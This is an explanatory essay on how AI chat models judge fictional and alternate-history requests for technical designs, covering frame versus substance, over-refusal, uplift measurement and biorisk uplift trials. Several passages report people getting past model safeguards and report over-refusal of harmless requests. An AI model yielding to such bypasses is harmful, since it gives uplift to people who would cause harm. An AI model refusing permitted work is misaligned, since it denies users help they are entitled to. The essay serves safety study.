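# How AI models should answer hypothetical and alternate-history requests for technical designs

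## What these requests are and why they are hard to judge

In a hypothetical or alternate-history request for a technical design, a user asks an AI chat model to work out a machine, substance or system for a world that does not exist. The user may be a novelist who needs a workshop scene, a teacher with a thought experiment, or someone wondering how an ancient war would have gone if one side had owned radios. Most of these requests are harmless, and a good answer is useful. A few are for dangerous things that would work just as well outside the story. A model has to distinguish the two using the text of the request, usually with no information about who wrote it.

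### How a chat model comes to answer or decline

A chat model's readiness to answer some requests and decline others comes mostly from training, not from checking each request against a list of forbidden questions. Developers first train the model to continue large amounts of text, then to imitate good replies. They often then train it on pairs of replies to the same request, with one reply in each pair labelled as better. Some pairs contain an answer and a refusal. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) includes two examples from a public training set of about 260,000 pairs. Both requests are for silly and rather tasteless fan fiction, and in both pairs the story is preferred to a one-line apology. Training on enough pairs like these makes a model more likely to comply. The researchers also found that a model was easier to talk out of its safeguards after training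 on the whole set.

The larger developers write down how they want their models to behave. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduces a document that Anthropic uses in training its model Claude, and warns that Claude's outputs may not always live up to it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which covers the models behind ChatGPT, comes with a similar admission. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers around the world have begun to publish such documents and that little independent guidance exists on how to write them. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI announced a new version of its Model Spec, organised around five values, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with its predecessor and judged the two philosophically and practically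 similar, so the 2025 wording remains a fair guide to how the company thinks.

Systems outside the model may also affect whether a request is answered. A service can run a classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that flags requests or answers falling under a rule, and OpenAI lists blocking specific requests among the precautions it may take outside the model. A novelist whose request is refused often cannot tell whether the refusal came from the model or the classifier.

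### Frame and substance

A novelist might ask an AI model how a Roman workshop in their book could build a steam engine. The request has a frame, which is the fictional setting (Rome, the workshop, the characters), and a substance, which is the technical content left in an answer without the frame. Here the substance is how a steam engine works and how to make one.

Three frames are common: hypothetical questions, fiction and alternate history. A hypothetical question states a condition and asks what would follow, without plot or characters. It might ask whether Roman smiths could have made a working steam engine. Fiction puts the same matter into a story, where a character explains or builds the engine. Alternate history is a setting that follows real history up to some event and then departs from it, so the smiths might succeed under a real emperor and the empire would develop from there.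 The frames overlap, since a novel can be an alternate history and a hypothetical question can grow into one. They differ in how much of the real world they tend to keep. A fantasy novel can power its engine with magic, but alternate history appeals largely because it explores what people could really have done, so its writers tend to want real metals and physics.

Bhalla and colleagues needed to separate framing from substance for a purpose unrelated to safety. They wanted to make a model more poetic only when it was doing creative writing, so they had to find the creative writing in their training set. For their "framing-vs-substance test", they had a large language model read the preferred reply in each pair and imagine it without its persona, fictional setting and decorative language. If what remained was educational, technical or otherwise functional, the reply did not count as creative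 writing. In one example, the prompt asks for a reply from Zorblax, an alien biologist, explaining three ways to reduce bias. The reply talks about life on Zorblax's planet, but its substance is advice on bias, so they class it as an explanation given "as an alien". World-building and alternate-universe writing count as creative under their rule, but technical explanations, tutorials and step-by-step instructions do not. The labelling model was also told to judge each reply by its content, whatever the prompt had asked for.

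The labelling model marked 7,997 of the 259,922 replies as creative, about 3%. When the researchers read samples, they found too many mistakes in the catch-all category for pieces that were not plainly fiction, verse, lyrics or screenplay. It wrongly included non-fiction speeches delivered in character and elaborate roleplay, so they dropped all 1,637 replies in the category. A capable model with a written definition and worked examples still made errors, mostly where frame and substance were most mixed, as they are in a request for a design inside a story.

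The rule was not designed to assess safety, and it has a further limit when used that way because it gives a whole reply one label. A chapter with characters and a plot is creative writing, but it can still contain a page of accurate instructions, and judging the danger means reading that page by itself. Removing the frame is still useful for assessing safety, but the label matters much less.

Removing the fictional frame from a request also doesn't settle whether what remains is dangerous. For example, one prompt that Bhalla and colleagues reproduce asks for a story about nuclear physics in the style of Dr. Seuss. Without the rhymes, the story would be a school-level lesson on protons and neutrons, which is fine to give anyone.

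OpenAI applies a related idea to the form of an answer. Under its 2025 Model Spec, material the model must not give out remains off limits when written backwards, in cipher or in another language. The 2026 version has a similar rule for models that act as well as write. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the model is to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like part of a simulation, unless explicitly instructed otherwise.

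### Four levels of detail

An answer can have one of four levels of technical substance. It can say that a thing exists, explain the principle it works on, give a design, or set out a procedure that someone could follow. The table shows these levels for the steam engine and for a "restricted device", meaning anything a developer would not want its model to teach people to build.

| Level | Steam engine in the Roman workshop | Restricted device in the same workshop |
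|---|---|---|
| Existence | The workshop has an engine that runs on steam | The workshop has the device, and the city fears it |
| Principle | Boiling water makes steam, and steam under pressure pushes a piston | The general kind of effect the device relies on |
| Design | Which parts the engine has, how big they are and how they fit together | The same information, for a device that would work |
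| Procedure | What the smiths do, in order and with measures, until the engine runs | The same information, usable in a real workshop |

Much technical knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both beneficial and harmful uses. OpenAI wants its models to give neutral facts about such knowledge but leave out step-by-step instructions, calculations and strategic insights that could raise the risk of harm. For example, a model may give a general overview of an illegal drug and its dangers, but not a recipe with exact quantities, temperatures and durations. Within the range of requests described here, this rule lets a model say that a technology exists and explain its principle, but not give the procedure for making it. Designs are harder to classify. A bare list of parts reads like an overview, but adding dimensions and the reasoning behind them brings it close to a set of instructions.

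A high level of detail is a problem only when the subject is one where detail is what an ill-intentioned person lacks. The model can explain the whole construction of a steam engine to the novelist, because that information isn't dangerous. Even a question about an alarming subject can be fine if it calls for little detail. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks whether a certain deadly virus is on the US government's list of controlled pathogens, and the right answer is a plain yes. The level of detail can also rise during a conversation. A novelist who has learned the principle of the engine may next ask what the boiler was made of, and then how the smiths stopped it from bursting.

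### Two requests in the same words

Suppose the novelist explains that a Roman workshop has stumbled on the steam engine, and asks how its craftsmen would have built one with the tools of the day, in enough detail to convince an engineer reading the book. If the message named the restricted device instead of the steam engine, no other word would need to change, and the reason given for wanting that much detail would be just as believable. Either message could come from an honest novelist or from someone who isn't writing a novel.

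A model cannot see whether the person sending a request has good or bad intentions. OpenAI tells its models to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous, and never to ask users to clarify their intent as a way of deciding whether to refuse. This is sensible because someone with a bad purpose can claim a good one. But a bad purpose that the user volunteers can change the answer. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for the volume of a sphere and says it is for a bomb. The model should refuse, even though the calculation is school geometry, because helping would amount to an endorsement.

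A good purpose can also change the answer, at least when the stakes are small. OpenAI says its models should refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting, but should give a shopkeeper a list of methods to look out for, without detailed instructions for carrying them out. The company concedes that a thief could use the list. It calls this "not ideal" but accepts it because nobody could withhold all knowledge that might conceivably be misused, and it treats any resulting theft as misuse by the human. This reasoning is persuasive for shoplifting, because the answer is general and the worst outcome is stolen stock. It would be a poor guide to the restricted device, where the novelist wants a procedure that could do far more harm.

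Requests for a steam engine or a restricted device are easy to judge once someone has identified the device. Most of the hard requests fall between these two, such as one for a design-level description of a component that has a dozen ordinary uses and one troubling one. Published examples help less with these than one would hope. Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the 2026 Model Spec is that several considerations already settle the answers to many of its added examples, so neither models nor readers learn what to do in a hard case.

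### Two errors, and who pays for them

A model can make two kinds of mistake. It can over-refuse, which means declining a request it should have answered, such as the one about the steam engine. It can also give uplift, which means making someone more likely to succeed at a harmful task than they would be with what they could otherwise use. People who build classifiers call the corresponding mistakes false positives (harmless items the classifier flags) and false negatives (harmful items it misses).

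Over-refusal includes more than the familiar apology. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of mistaken refusals, includes the instructions its human evaluators used to label replies to requests that look harmful but are not. Under these instructions, a reply counts as a refusal if it seems helpful but withholds the core information, or if it dwells on risks and ethics and never addresses the request. A reply that addresses the user's purpose through a hypothetical scenario counts as compliance, even if the user's premise is mistaken. By that standard, a model that told the novelist that Rome had no steam engines and then offered only a vague paragraph on ancient craftsmanship would have refused. The label describes only the reply, and withholding the core information is an error only if the request was harmless.

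Over-refusal harms the person asking. The practical harm is often small, such as an afternoon in the library or a less detailed scene, but the refusal itself can also hurt. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied refusals from 16 models across 14 categories of harm, drawing on the idea in linguistics that a refusal can threaten the self-image of the person who asked. The refusals were mostly explicit and strongly moralising. When the models tried to soften them, they mainly offered a safer alternative and did little to repair the relationship with the user. A moral judgment may suit some requests, but an innocent novelist would hear an accusation. In *Beyond Compliance* (2026), a study of creative writers in which the refusals had nothing to do with safety, one participant wanted "a reasonable reason" to make a refusal easier to accept, and a model that has misread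 the request would struggle to give one.

The harm from uplift falls on people who took no part in the conversation. They cannot complain about the answer because they do not know it was given, and tracing the harm to one reply among millions may be impossible. Such cases should be much rarer than refusals that annoy novelists, but a single one could be much worse. A novelist who is refused can complain, switch to another model or post a screenshot, so a developer that listens only to its users will hear a lot about needless refusals and almost nothing about harmful answers.

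## What carries over from an imagined world, and what a story needs

A novelist whose request a model has refused may object that it was only for a story. The objection deserves a proper answer, because it is right about most fiction. Written out in full, it has four premises:

1. The answer will be part of a work of fiction.
2. Authors do not present what they write in fiction as true of the real world.
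3. If nobody presents a passage as true of the real world, nobody can learn from it how to do anything in the real world.
4. A passage from which nobody can learn how to do anything gives no help to someone who wants to do harm.

If all four premises hold, the answer is harmless. The first is true if the novelist is honest, and we can assume that here. The second is nearly right. Köppe and Langkau point out that authors do not usually assert what they write in a novel, and that it need not be true, as with the location Harper Lee gives for the town of Maycomb in *To Kill a Mockingbird*. But some novels are partly meant to inform. Currie, Ferguson and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Fiction*, note that Victor Hugo meant much of *Notre Dame de Paris* to inform readers about the cathedral, and that the book influenced later restorations. The fourth premise holds if the harm in question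 is uplift, though a story can hurt people in other ways.

Only the third premise fails. A reader can learn to build a boiler from a passage if the design would work and the description is clear enough to follow. The author's attitude to the passage makes no difference, so a boiler built from a novel holds its pressure or bursts for the same reasons as one built from a manual.

### What holds in a story when the author is silent

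Someone could still defend the third premise by saying that the engineering in a story belongs to the story's world and has no bearing on ours. Philosophers of fiction have worked on the closely related question of how readers know things about a story that its author never wrote. The best-known answer, from David Lewis's *Truth in fiction* (1978), uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. Lewis considers all the worlds in which someone tells the story as known fact and picks out those that differ least from ours. Whatever holds in those worlds is true in the story.

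The literary theorist Marie-Laure Ryan gives the more exact wording. For a fiction *f* and a claim φ, as Ryan, in *Possible Worlds and Cognition*, reports it, "in the fiction *f*, φ" is true if and only if some world where someone tells *f* as known fact and φ is true differs less from our world, on balance, than any world where someone tells *f* as known fact and φ is false. (Stories that contradict themselves need separate treatment.)

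Suppose the novelist writes that Roman smiths boil water in a closed bronze cylinder with a piston, and never mentions what the steam does. The text fits both worlds where the steam pushes the piston and worlds where it doesn't. Worlds where it doesn't would need a new physics of gases, which nothing in the text calls for. Those worlds are therefore further from ours, so in the novel the steam pushes the piston.

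Lewis also offered a second version, which measures distance from the world as the author's community believed it to be. The two versions give different answers when the community was wrong. In *The Real Foundation of Fictional Worlds*, Friend discusses a case from the philosopher Kendall Walton in which people who think the earth is flat tell a story that ends with a ship sailing past the horizon. The ship sails safely on under the first version but is in trouble under the second. The choice hardly matters for a present-day novelist asking about boilers, because engineers' current beliefs about boilers are mostly correct.

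Ryan calls the general idea the principle of minimal departure: readers imagine a story's world as close to their own as they can, and change only what the text requires. *Possible Worlds*, an entry in an online handbook of narrative theory, gives the example of a winged horse, which readers picture as an ordinary horse with wings. Some critics have objected that very strange fiction works the other way, with readers expecting as much difference as possible. Ryan replies that nobody could follow such a rule, because there is no way to decide whether a cow, a rainbow or the square root of −1 differs most from an insect. Even when reading Kafka, people use what they know about insects to picture Gregor Samsa with six legs.

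Friend's version of the idea is the most useful for technical requests. Everything true in reality is also true in the story unless the work excludes it, and excluding one fact leaves the rest in place. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, mice helped create the earth and a spaceship's drive isn't limited by the speed of light. Readers drop the physics that the book contradicts but still explain the characters, including the aliens, by ordinary human psychology. If they had to work out what else would be true in such a universe, they could rely on almost nothing.

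Some experimental evidence supports this, though it is weaker than the philosophical claim. Friend describes a study by Weisberg and Goodstein (2009), who gave people three short stories, from realistic to very unrealistic, and asked whether facts the stories never mentioned were true in them. For the realistic story, participants accepted about three quarters of the mathematical and scientific facts. For the stranger stories, they accepted the mathematical facts just as often, but only about half of the scientific ones. So readers are less likely to assume that a story's world matches ours as the story gets stranger.

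A model that fills in the details of the Roman workshop has the same gaps to fill as the author. Unless the request changes the physics, the model has little reason to invent any, so the engineering in its answer comes from the real world and will usually work there.

### What readers take away

Psychologists have tested whether people carry facts out of fiction. In *Learning Facts From Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) had people read short stories containing information about the real world. The readers relied on the stories even when these contradicted fairly well-known facts. *Learning errors from fiction* (2006) tested whether warning students that the stories contained errors would reduce this reliance. It did not, and neither did simpler stories, which should have left readers more attention for spotting mistakes. A third experiment reduced the effect without removing it.

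Readers also learn things that a story implies but never states. In *Inferring facts from fiction*, participants combined separate references to the real world, drew the conclusion and remembered it later. They did so whether the references were next to each other or many sentences apart, and whether the conclusion was right or wrong.

This evidence concerns general knowledge and doesn't measure whether a reader could follow a procedure taken from a story. It is enough to refute the third premise, but it also gives the sceptic some support, because people who pick up facts from fiction evidently pick up errors too. Currie and colleagues illustrate this with Hilary Mantel's novels about Thomas Cromwell. A reader can reasonably come away believing that Anne Boleyn was executed, since historical novelists keep to the major events, but has much weaker grounds for believing that she was as malign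 as Mantel makes her. The problem is worse with a design, because someone working from a published thriller can't tell which dimension the author made up.

That is a fair reason to worry less about novels, but it applies much less to a chat with an AI model, where the user can ask which parts are invented, request a correction, and compare the answer with other sources. The request itself may also establish that the details are meant to be accurate. Lewis (1983) observed in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"* that an author and an audience can have an understanding that the fiction will not depart, on general questions, from what the author takes to be true. An audience that knows the author is well informed can then learn from the story. When a user asks for enough detail to convince an engineer and the model complies, they have reached that kind of understanding.

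### Three kinds of departure

A design from an imagined world carries over if it would work in the real world as described. That depends on what the author has changed.

Changing historical events doesn't change whether a design works. Suppose the emperor Hadrian pays for the workshop and Rome has railways by the year 200. The boiling of water and the strength of bronze are the same as in our world, so an engine that could pull Hadrian's train could pull one today. The same is true of a history in which a different side wins a war or an inventor lives ten years longer. Most alternate history changes only events like these, so its frame offers almost no protection.

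Changing the tools or materials in an imagined world can make a design easier or harder to copy in the real one. Taking something away tends to make it easier. If the people in a story have no metal and raise water with a pump of bamboo, leather and cord, anyone with basic tools could build the same pump. Adding something that doesn't exist makes a design harder to copy, but only while nothing real can replace it. A glider made from an invented wood, as light as cork and as strong as steel, wouldn't fly if someone built it in pine, but it might in a modern composite. The reader would then have a working wing shape, which was the hard part of the design. A model should ask what the invented material does in the design and whether any available material could do the same.

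A design that depends on changed laws of nature does not carry over. A clock that runs forever because its world has no friction will soon stop in ours. But Friend's point about local exclusions applies here, since only the parts that depend on the changed law fail. A model therefore has to judge an answer part by part. If a dragon heats the boiler of the Roman engine, the boiler, piston and valves would work just as well over a coal fire. And if a user stipulates a universe with its own physics but the answer relies entirely on ordinary mechanics, the answer still carries over.

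A design can carry over completely from an imagined world and still be harmless, as the steam engine does. Checking whether a design carries over matters for the restricted device, because it shows whether the imagined world has removed anything that would make the answer usable in the real one.

### Why the date of a setting is no guide

An ancient setting does not by itself make a request safer than a modern one, even if the technology of the period was crude and is widely known, because the model's answer can draw on modern knowledge. Roman smiths had no theory of steam pressure. A model describing how they might have built an engine supplies that theory, along with what engineers have since learned about why boilers burst.

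Setting a request in an early period can even make the answer more usable, because a person without a factory can build a design restricted to hand tools and common materials. Hobbyists would enjoy such a design for a steam engine, but for a restricted device it would remove one of the obstacles that keep people from making one.

Future settings are no more reliable. A starship drive that nobody knows how to build reveals nothing usable, but a story set decades ahead can also contain today's technology under a new name. In 1945 the American writer Philip Wylie was trying to sell magazines a story, set in 1965, in which surviving Nazis hide atomic bombs in a Wyoming cave. According to the New York Review of Science Fiction's *Beyond "Deadline"* (2017), a note from that July in the files of Wylie's agent records that the War Department objected and the sale was cancelled. The Department was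 concerned about what American scientists were doing that summer, and setting the story twenty years later did not lessen that concern.

### What accuracy gives a story

These requests are difficult because technical detail is close to the point of the exercise for some writers, so a model can't leave it out without losing something they want. Berger (1979), in *Nuclear Energy*, describes a long-standing rule in science fiction that stories should start from scientific concepts extrapolated from existing data. Hugo Gernsback promoted it in *Amazing Stories*, which he began publishing in 1926. The rule was not always easy to follow, and Berger notes that the physics of the day sometimes embarrassed writers. In the magazines of the 1940s, technical explanations that ran for pages and did little for the plot were often what readers most wanted.

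Friend (2023) gives philosophical grounds for taking this taste seriously. *Fiction, Belief and Understanding* argues that readers use their knowledge of the world to understand a story and take new knowledge away from it in a single process. When Tolstoy writes that Anna Karenina saw someone ringing the front doorbell, a reader can learn that nineteenth-century Russia had doorbells. Friend tentatively suggests that accuracy may therefore add to a book's literary value as well as its value as a source of facts.

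Lewis's argument that a story can show something is possible fits alternate history even better. Lewis was unsure whether a beggar could be dignified, and thought a convincing story about one would settle the matter. The story would have to be worked out more fully than the examples philosophers normally use. "Could the Romans have built a steam engine?" is a question of the same kind, and a novel can't answer it without showing how they could have built one. Lewis also warns that fiction can persuade people that impossible things are possible.

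Fiction can also test plans. Currie and colleagues discuss *Fail Safe*, a 1964 film meant to show how an accidental nuclear attack could happen despite American bomber command's controls. An imagined failure can be very useful to the people responsible for such a plan, because waiting for a real one is a poor way to find weaknesses. The filmmakers appear to have got the procedures wrong, which weakens the film as a warning, but Currie and colleagues still think a realistic scenario could reveal such weaknesses. It would need accurate detail about the controls, which would also interest an attacker.

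### Cleve Cartmill's "Deadline"

The best-documented quarrel over technical detail in a story took place in 1944. Cleve Cartmill, a minor American writer, had proposed a super-bomb story to John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding Science-Fiction*. Campbell had studied at MIT and followed atomic research closely. From August 1943 he sent Cartmill letters explaining how such a bomb might work. Cartmill gave these explanations, nearly word for word, to his hero, an agent of the "Seilla" ("Allies" backwards) who is trying to destroy the bomb of the "Sixa" ("Axis" backwards). Campbell ran the story, "Deadline", in the March 1944 issue, while the real bomb was still secret.

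On March 8 an officer of the Counter-Intelligence Corps appeared unannounced at Campbell's office. Wellerstein (2014), in *Death dust, 1941*, says the FBI made the visit, but the New York Review of Science Fiction names the officer and the corps. Investigators then monitored Cartmill's mail and had his letter carrier ask about the story. Cartmill at first insisted that nobody had given him the science, but in May he gave in and showed an agent the letters from Campbell.

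Accounts differ on where Campbell got the material. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Cartmill, Cleve*, Campbell persuaded the authorities, truthfully, that the research had used only what was available in public libraries. But a reader's comment under Wellerstein's article quotes a letter of January 1940 in which Campbell describes spending half a day talking with nuclear researchers at Columbia University. Knowing that the facts were public would have been little comfort to a security officer at Oak Ridge, where the government was producing material for the bomb, because Cartmill had gathered them in one convenient place. Campbell received a stern letter, and *Astounding* carried no more atomic war stories for about a year.

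People who knew the field disagreed about the story's science. One engineer whom the investigators interviewed called it "utterly fantastic", while another science fiction writer thought it "quite accurate". Wellerstein finds little truth in the story's specifics. There is no sign that any enemy learned anything from it, so the affair is evidence only of what officials feared.

In June 1943, the US Office of Censorship asked newspapers and broadcasters to avoid atomic subjects, but it overlooked fiction. In April 1944 one of its officials, Jake Lockhart, wrote to the publisher of a thriller called *The Last Secret*, whose author had copied a claim about atomic explosives almost directly from a newspaper. Lockhart warned that fiction containing restricted facts could inform the enemy "as readily as any other form of published material", which contradicts the third premise. When a paperback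 edition came out the following year, he again judged the book by its content rather than its fictional frame, and let it pass because it was "a load of poppycock".

In April 1945 a newspaper strip had Superman survive a blast from an atom smasher, and Lieutenant Colonel John Lansdale wrote that the comic treatment would make people take the machine less seriously. That seems right, since a silly setting can lower a reader's interest in a subject. But the strip had very little technical substance, and putting a working design inside a joke would not change the design.

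### Convincing a reader and building the thing

So writers who want accuracy have a real case. The standard reply is that a story has to seem plausible to its readers, which takes far less than a working procedure.

Famous stories have worked without accurate technical details. In one Sherlock Holmes story, Holmes concludes that a murderer's snake climbed a rope to reach its victim. The snake is a Russell's viper, which is not a constrictor and so could not have climbed the rope, according to Futility Closet's *Truth in Fiction* (2014). Lewis discussed the case and mentioned that the story never quite confirms that Holmes was right, but most readers never need a way to explain the error. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1914 and made up an element to power them, and the novel works without a real one. Even in "Deadline", hardly any of the technical material is necessary to the plot, except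 to prove that the agent knows what he is talking about.

Richard Walsh, a critic of minimal departure whom Ryan quotes, helps explain why when he argues that readers stop drawing inferences once these no longer seem relevant to the story. Someone reading about the Roman workshop will wonder whether the engine is going to burst and who is standing next to it, but few readers will check the thickness of the boiler wall. The scene convinces them mostly through heat, noise, a smith with a bandaged hand, and perhaps one exact term used correctly. A model can supply all of that for a restricted device while staying at the level of existence or principle. A later section covers partial answers based on this idea.

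The reply is weaker for specialist readers. Friend (2023) quotes a paragraph of scores from a cricket memoir that is baffling to anyone who doesn't know the game but clear to anyone who does. An engineer reads a boiler scene the way a cricket follower reads those scores, and will see at once that the smiths have left no way to release the pressure. But mistakes are what put the engineer off, and leaving out a detail is not a mistake. A chapter can be correct in everything it mentions and still omit too much to work as instructions. The reply therefore still holds for most expert readers, though not for those who buy the book for its technical detail.

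This largely doesn't hold for historians. A historian who asks whether Roman smiths could have made a cylinder tight enough to hold steam is asking whether a procedure works. A paragraph that is only plausible would be worse than no answer, because the historian could mistake it for a real one.

Teaching requests are harder still to answer. An engineering teacher who sets a problem in an imaginary world wants designs that would function, because students learn by finding out why they fail. In the experiments on learning from stories, people remembered errors they had read in fiction, even after a warning, so a model that quietly altered details to make a design unworkable would teach honest students false things. Saying openly that something has been left out avoids this, though it makes the lesson less complete. A model has no reason to leave anything out of a steam engine design. The teacher's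 need is just as real for a restricted device, but anyone else who sent the same request would also get a working design.

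## Technical uplift: what it means and how it has been measured

A working design for a restricted device does harm only if it brings somebody closer to having one. Uplift is the help a model's answer gives to someone who could build the device with it but not without it. An engineer who could have built the device anyway gets no uplift, and neither does a person who would fail even with the answer. Almost all the human studies of uplift described here concern biology, where developers fear the worst outcomes. According to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), every safety framework from a leading AI developer mentioned biological risk by July 2025.

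### A difference between two chances

Uplift on a harmful task is the chance that a person succeeds with the model, minus the chance that the same person succeeds with the best alternative:

*U* = *p*₁ − *p*₀

Here *p*₁ is the chance with the model and *p*₀ the chance without it. In both cases, the person can use other sources, including search engines, textbooks, knowledgeable friends and other AI models.

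The difference is called absolute uplift. Researchers often report the ratio *p*₁/*p*₀ instead, which is called relative uplift. The two can lead to different conclusions, as in this example with invented numbers for a restricted device.

| Who tries | Without the model | With the model | Absolute uplift | Relative uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.1% | 1% | 0.9 points | 10× |
| Person with some training | 20% | 40% | 20 points | 2× |
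| Specialist | 90% | 95% | 5 points | 1.06× |

The model helps the novice most when uplift is measured as a ratio, but measured as a difference, it helps the person with some training over twenty times as much as the novice. Which group poses more danger also depends on how many people attempt the task. If 10,000 novices and 100 people with some training try, the model adds 90 successes among the novices and 20 among the others. With only 1,000 novices it adds 9, and the trained group becomes the bigger worry. Multiplying absolute uplift by the number of attempts gives the number of extra successes. Calculating that number from a ratio also requires *p*₀. A ratio can also look dramatic when *p*₀ is tiny, since going from one chance in a million to one in a hundred thousand is tenfold uplift.

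Measured uplift depends as much on what a model is compared with as on how the difference is calculated. Suppose two developers release equally capable models on the same day. If each counts the other's model as an available alternative, each can truthfully report that its own adds nothing, even though novices can now do more than before. Anthropic avoided this problem in its 2025 system card (a developer's report on a model's tests) for Claude Opus 4 by measuring success against the tools available in 2023. A fixed date is better for judging how much danger AI has added overall, but the fair way to judge whether a particular answer would make a difference today is to compare it with what the person can already use.

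### Alarming topics, novices and experts

How alarming a request sounds is a poor guide to how much uplift the answer would provide. A novelist may ask how a city would live with a restricted device, and a model can answer at length without improving anyone's chance of building one. The answer to a harmless-sounding question about why a certain part keeps cracking could greatly help someone who has already built the rest. A model may also have reasons other than uplift to refuse, as in OpenAI's example of the self-declared bomb-maker.

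How much an answer helps can depend on what the person already knows. A novice doesn't know what to look for, which source to trust or what has gone wrong. An expert knows most of that and is more likely to lack time or knowledge from a neighbouring field. An explanation of basics could therefore help a novice but not an expert, while a terse comment on a hard design problem might help only the expert. A model seldom knows which of them is asking, and a study of one group is weak evidence about the other.

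### The first studies, in early 2024

Two early studies compared people who had a chat model with people who had only the internet, and neither found a clear difference. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, described a red-team exercise, in which researchers play the attacker. Twelve teams of three had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write a plan for a biological attack. For each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two also had a chat model from the summer of 2023.

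Eight specialists in biology and security scored the plans on a nine-point scale. Teams with a model averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). None of the plans was good enough to carry out.

Mouton and colleagues also ran three extra teams, all with access to a model. Two had little experience of biology or chat models, and they produced the worst and third-worst plans of the fifteen. The third team was skilled at getting round a model's safeguards and scored highest, though fewer judges marked its plan. The researchers attributed its success to diligent reading of academic papers, and concluded that a team's make-up mattered more than whether it had a model. When teams vary this much, a comparison with only four internet-only teams can reveal only a very large effect. One of the models also refused so many detailed questions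 that its users returned to web searches, so for those teams the exercise tested the model's refusals as much as its knowledge.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a larger trial with 50 students and 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience. Researchers randomly gave half of each group GPT-4 as well as the internet, while the rest had only the internet. Specialists then marked the written answers out of ten. GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. None of the differences was statistically significant after the usual correction for making many comparisons, though the difference in overall accuracy would have been if nothing else had been measured.

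The trial cannot show whether experts gain more from a model than students do, because the two groups used different versions of GPT-4. The experts had a special version that did not refuse, while the students had the public one and spent a fair amount of their time trying to get past its safeguards.

OpenAI also pointed out that significance tests are designed mainly to prevent false alarms, but missing a real effect can do far more harm than a false alarm when the thing being tested might be dangerous. This applies to every study here. A statistically insignificant increase of 0.88 is weak evidence of uplift, and even weaker evidence of no uplift. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned against treating either study as conclusive.

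### Claude Opus 4 and the marking of plans

Such trials remained rare. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which compares seven AI companies, lists one for Anthropic and none for the other six. Anthropic ran that trial before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans.

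The internet-only group averaged 25%, compared with 63% for the group with Claude Opus 4 and 42% for a group with the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. For Opus 4, the absolute gain was 38 percentage points and the relative gain, as Anthropic calculated it, was 2.53 times. These effects are much bigger than any reported in 2024, though the groups were very small and the scores within each varied widely.

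A plan's score does not measure its chance of success. Every participant's plan contained critical failures, and a plan that scores 63% will still fail if one fatal mistake goes uncorrected. How the scores relate to the real *p*₁ and *p*₀ depends on whether the planner would find and fix the mistake. Anthropic acknowledges that text-based trials are much weaker proxies for the real world, where people also need materials, practical skill and persistence.

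Anthropic's threat analysis had put significant additional risk at a relative uplift of 5 or more, or a "raw uplift" of 0.8 or more, and acceptable risk at a relative uplift of 2.8 or less. Opus 4's result was in the acceptable range, but the company considered it too close to the limit to rule out danger and released the model with stricter protections as a precaution. That was sensible, because no result in this trial could have reached either of the upper thresholds. The better the control group does, the lower the maximum possible value of both measures. The internet-only group scored 25%, so a group with perfect plans would have reached a relative uplift of only 4, and a raw uplift of only 0.75 if that term means the difference between the scores.

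### Novices at a computer and in a laboratory

Two studies published in February 2026 gave novices the leading models of mid-2025 and got results that seem to contradict each other. In one, the novices improved greatly, while in the other they finished their tasks no more often than people without AI.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested people on eight sets of computer-based problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between working with AI models and working with only the internet. Another 47, who had studied science or engineering and could program, did longer tasks under one condition or the other. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%.

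The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, though the paper describes it as novices with models being 4.16 times as accurate. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so 5% corresponds to odds of about 0.05 and 17% to odds of about 0.20. The relative uplift is 17% divided by 5%, or about 3.4, and the absolute uplift is about 12 percentage points. All three figures describe the same result, in which novices with the best models of the day still got about five in six answers wrong.

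Even so, the problems were hard enough that novices with models beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. On many sets, the models scored higher alone than when novices used them, so the participants were not using the models to their full ability. The public safeguards did little to stop the participants, about 90% of whom gave no sign of difficulty getting around them.

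The other study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), tested novices in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet and AI models. Everyone first had four hours of training in how to use such models, then worked over eight weeks, without human guidance, on five laboratory tasks that together modelled a dual-use procedure. The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks.

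Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for far more successes. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

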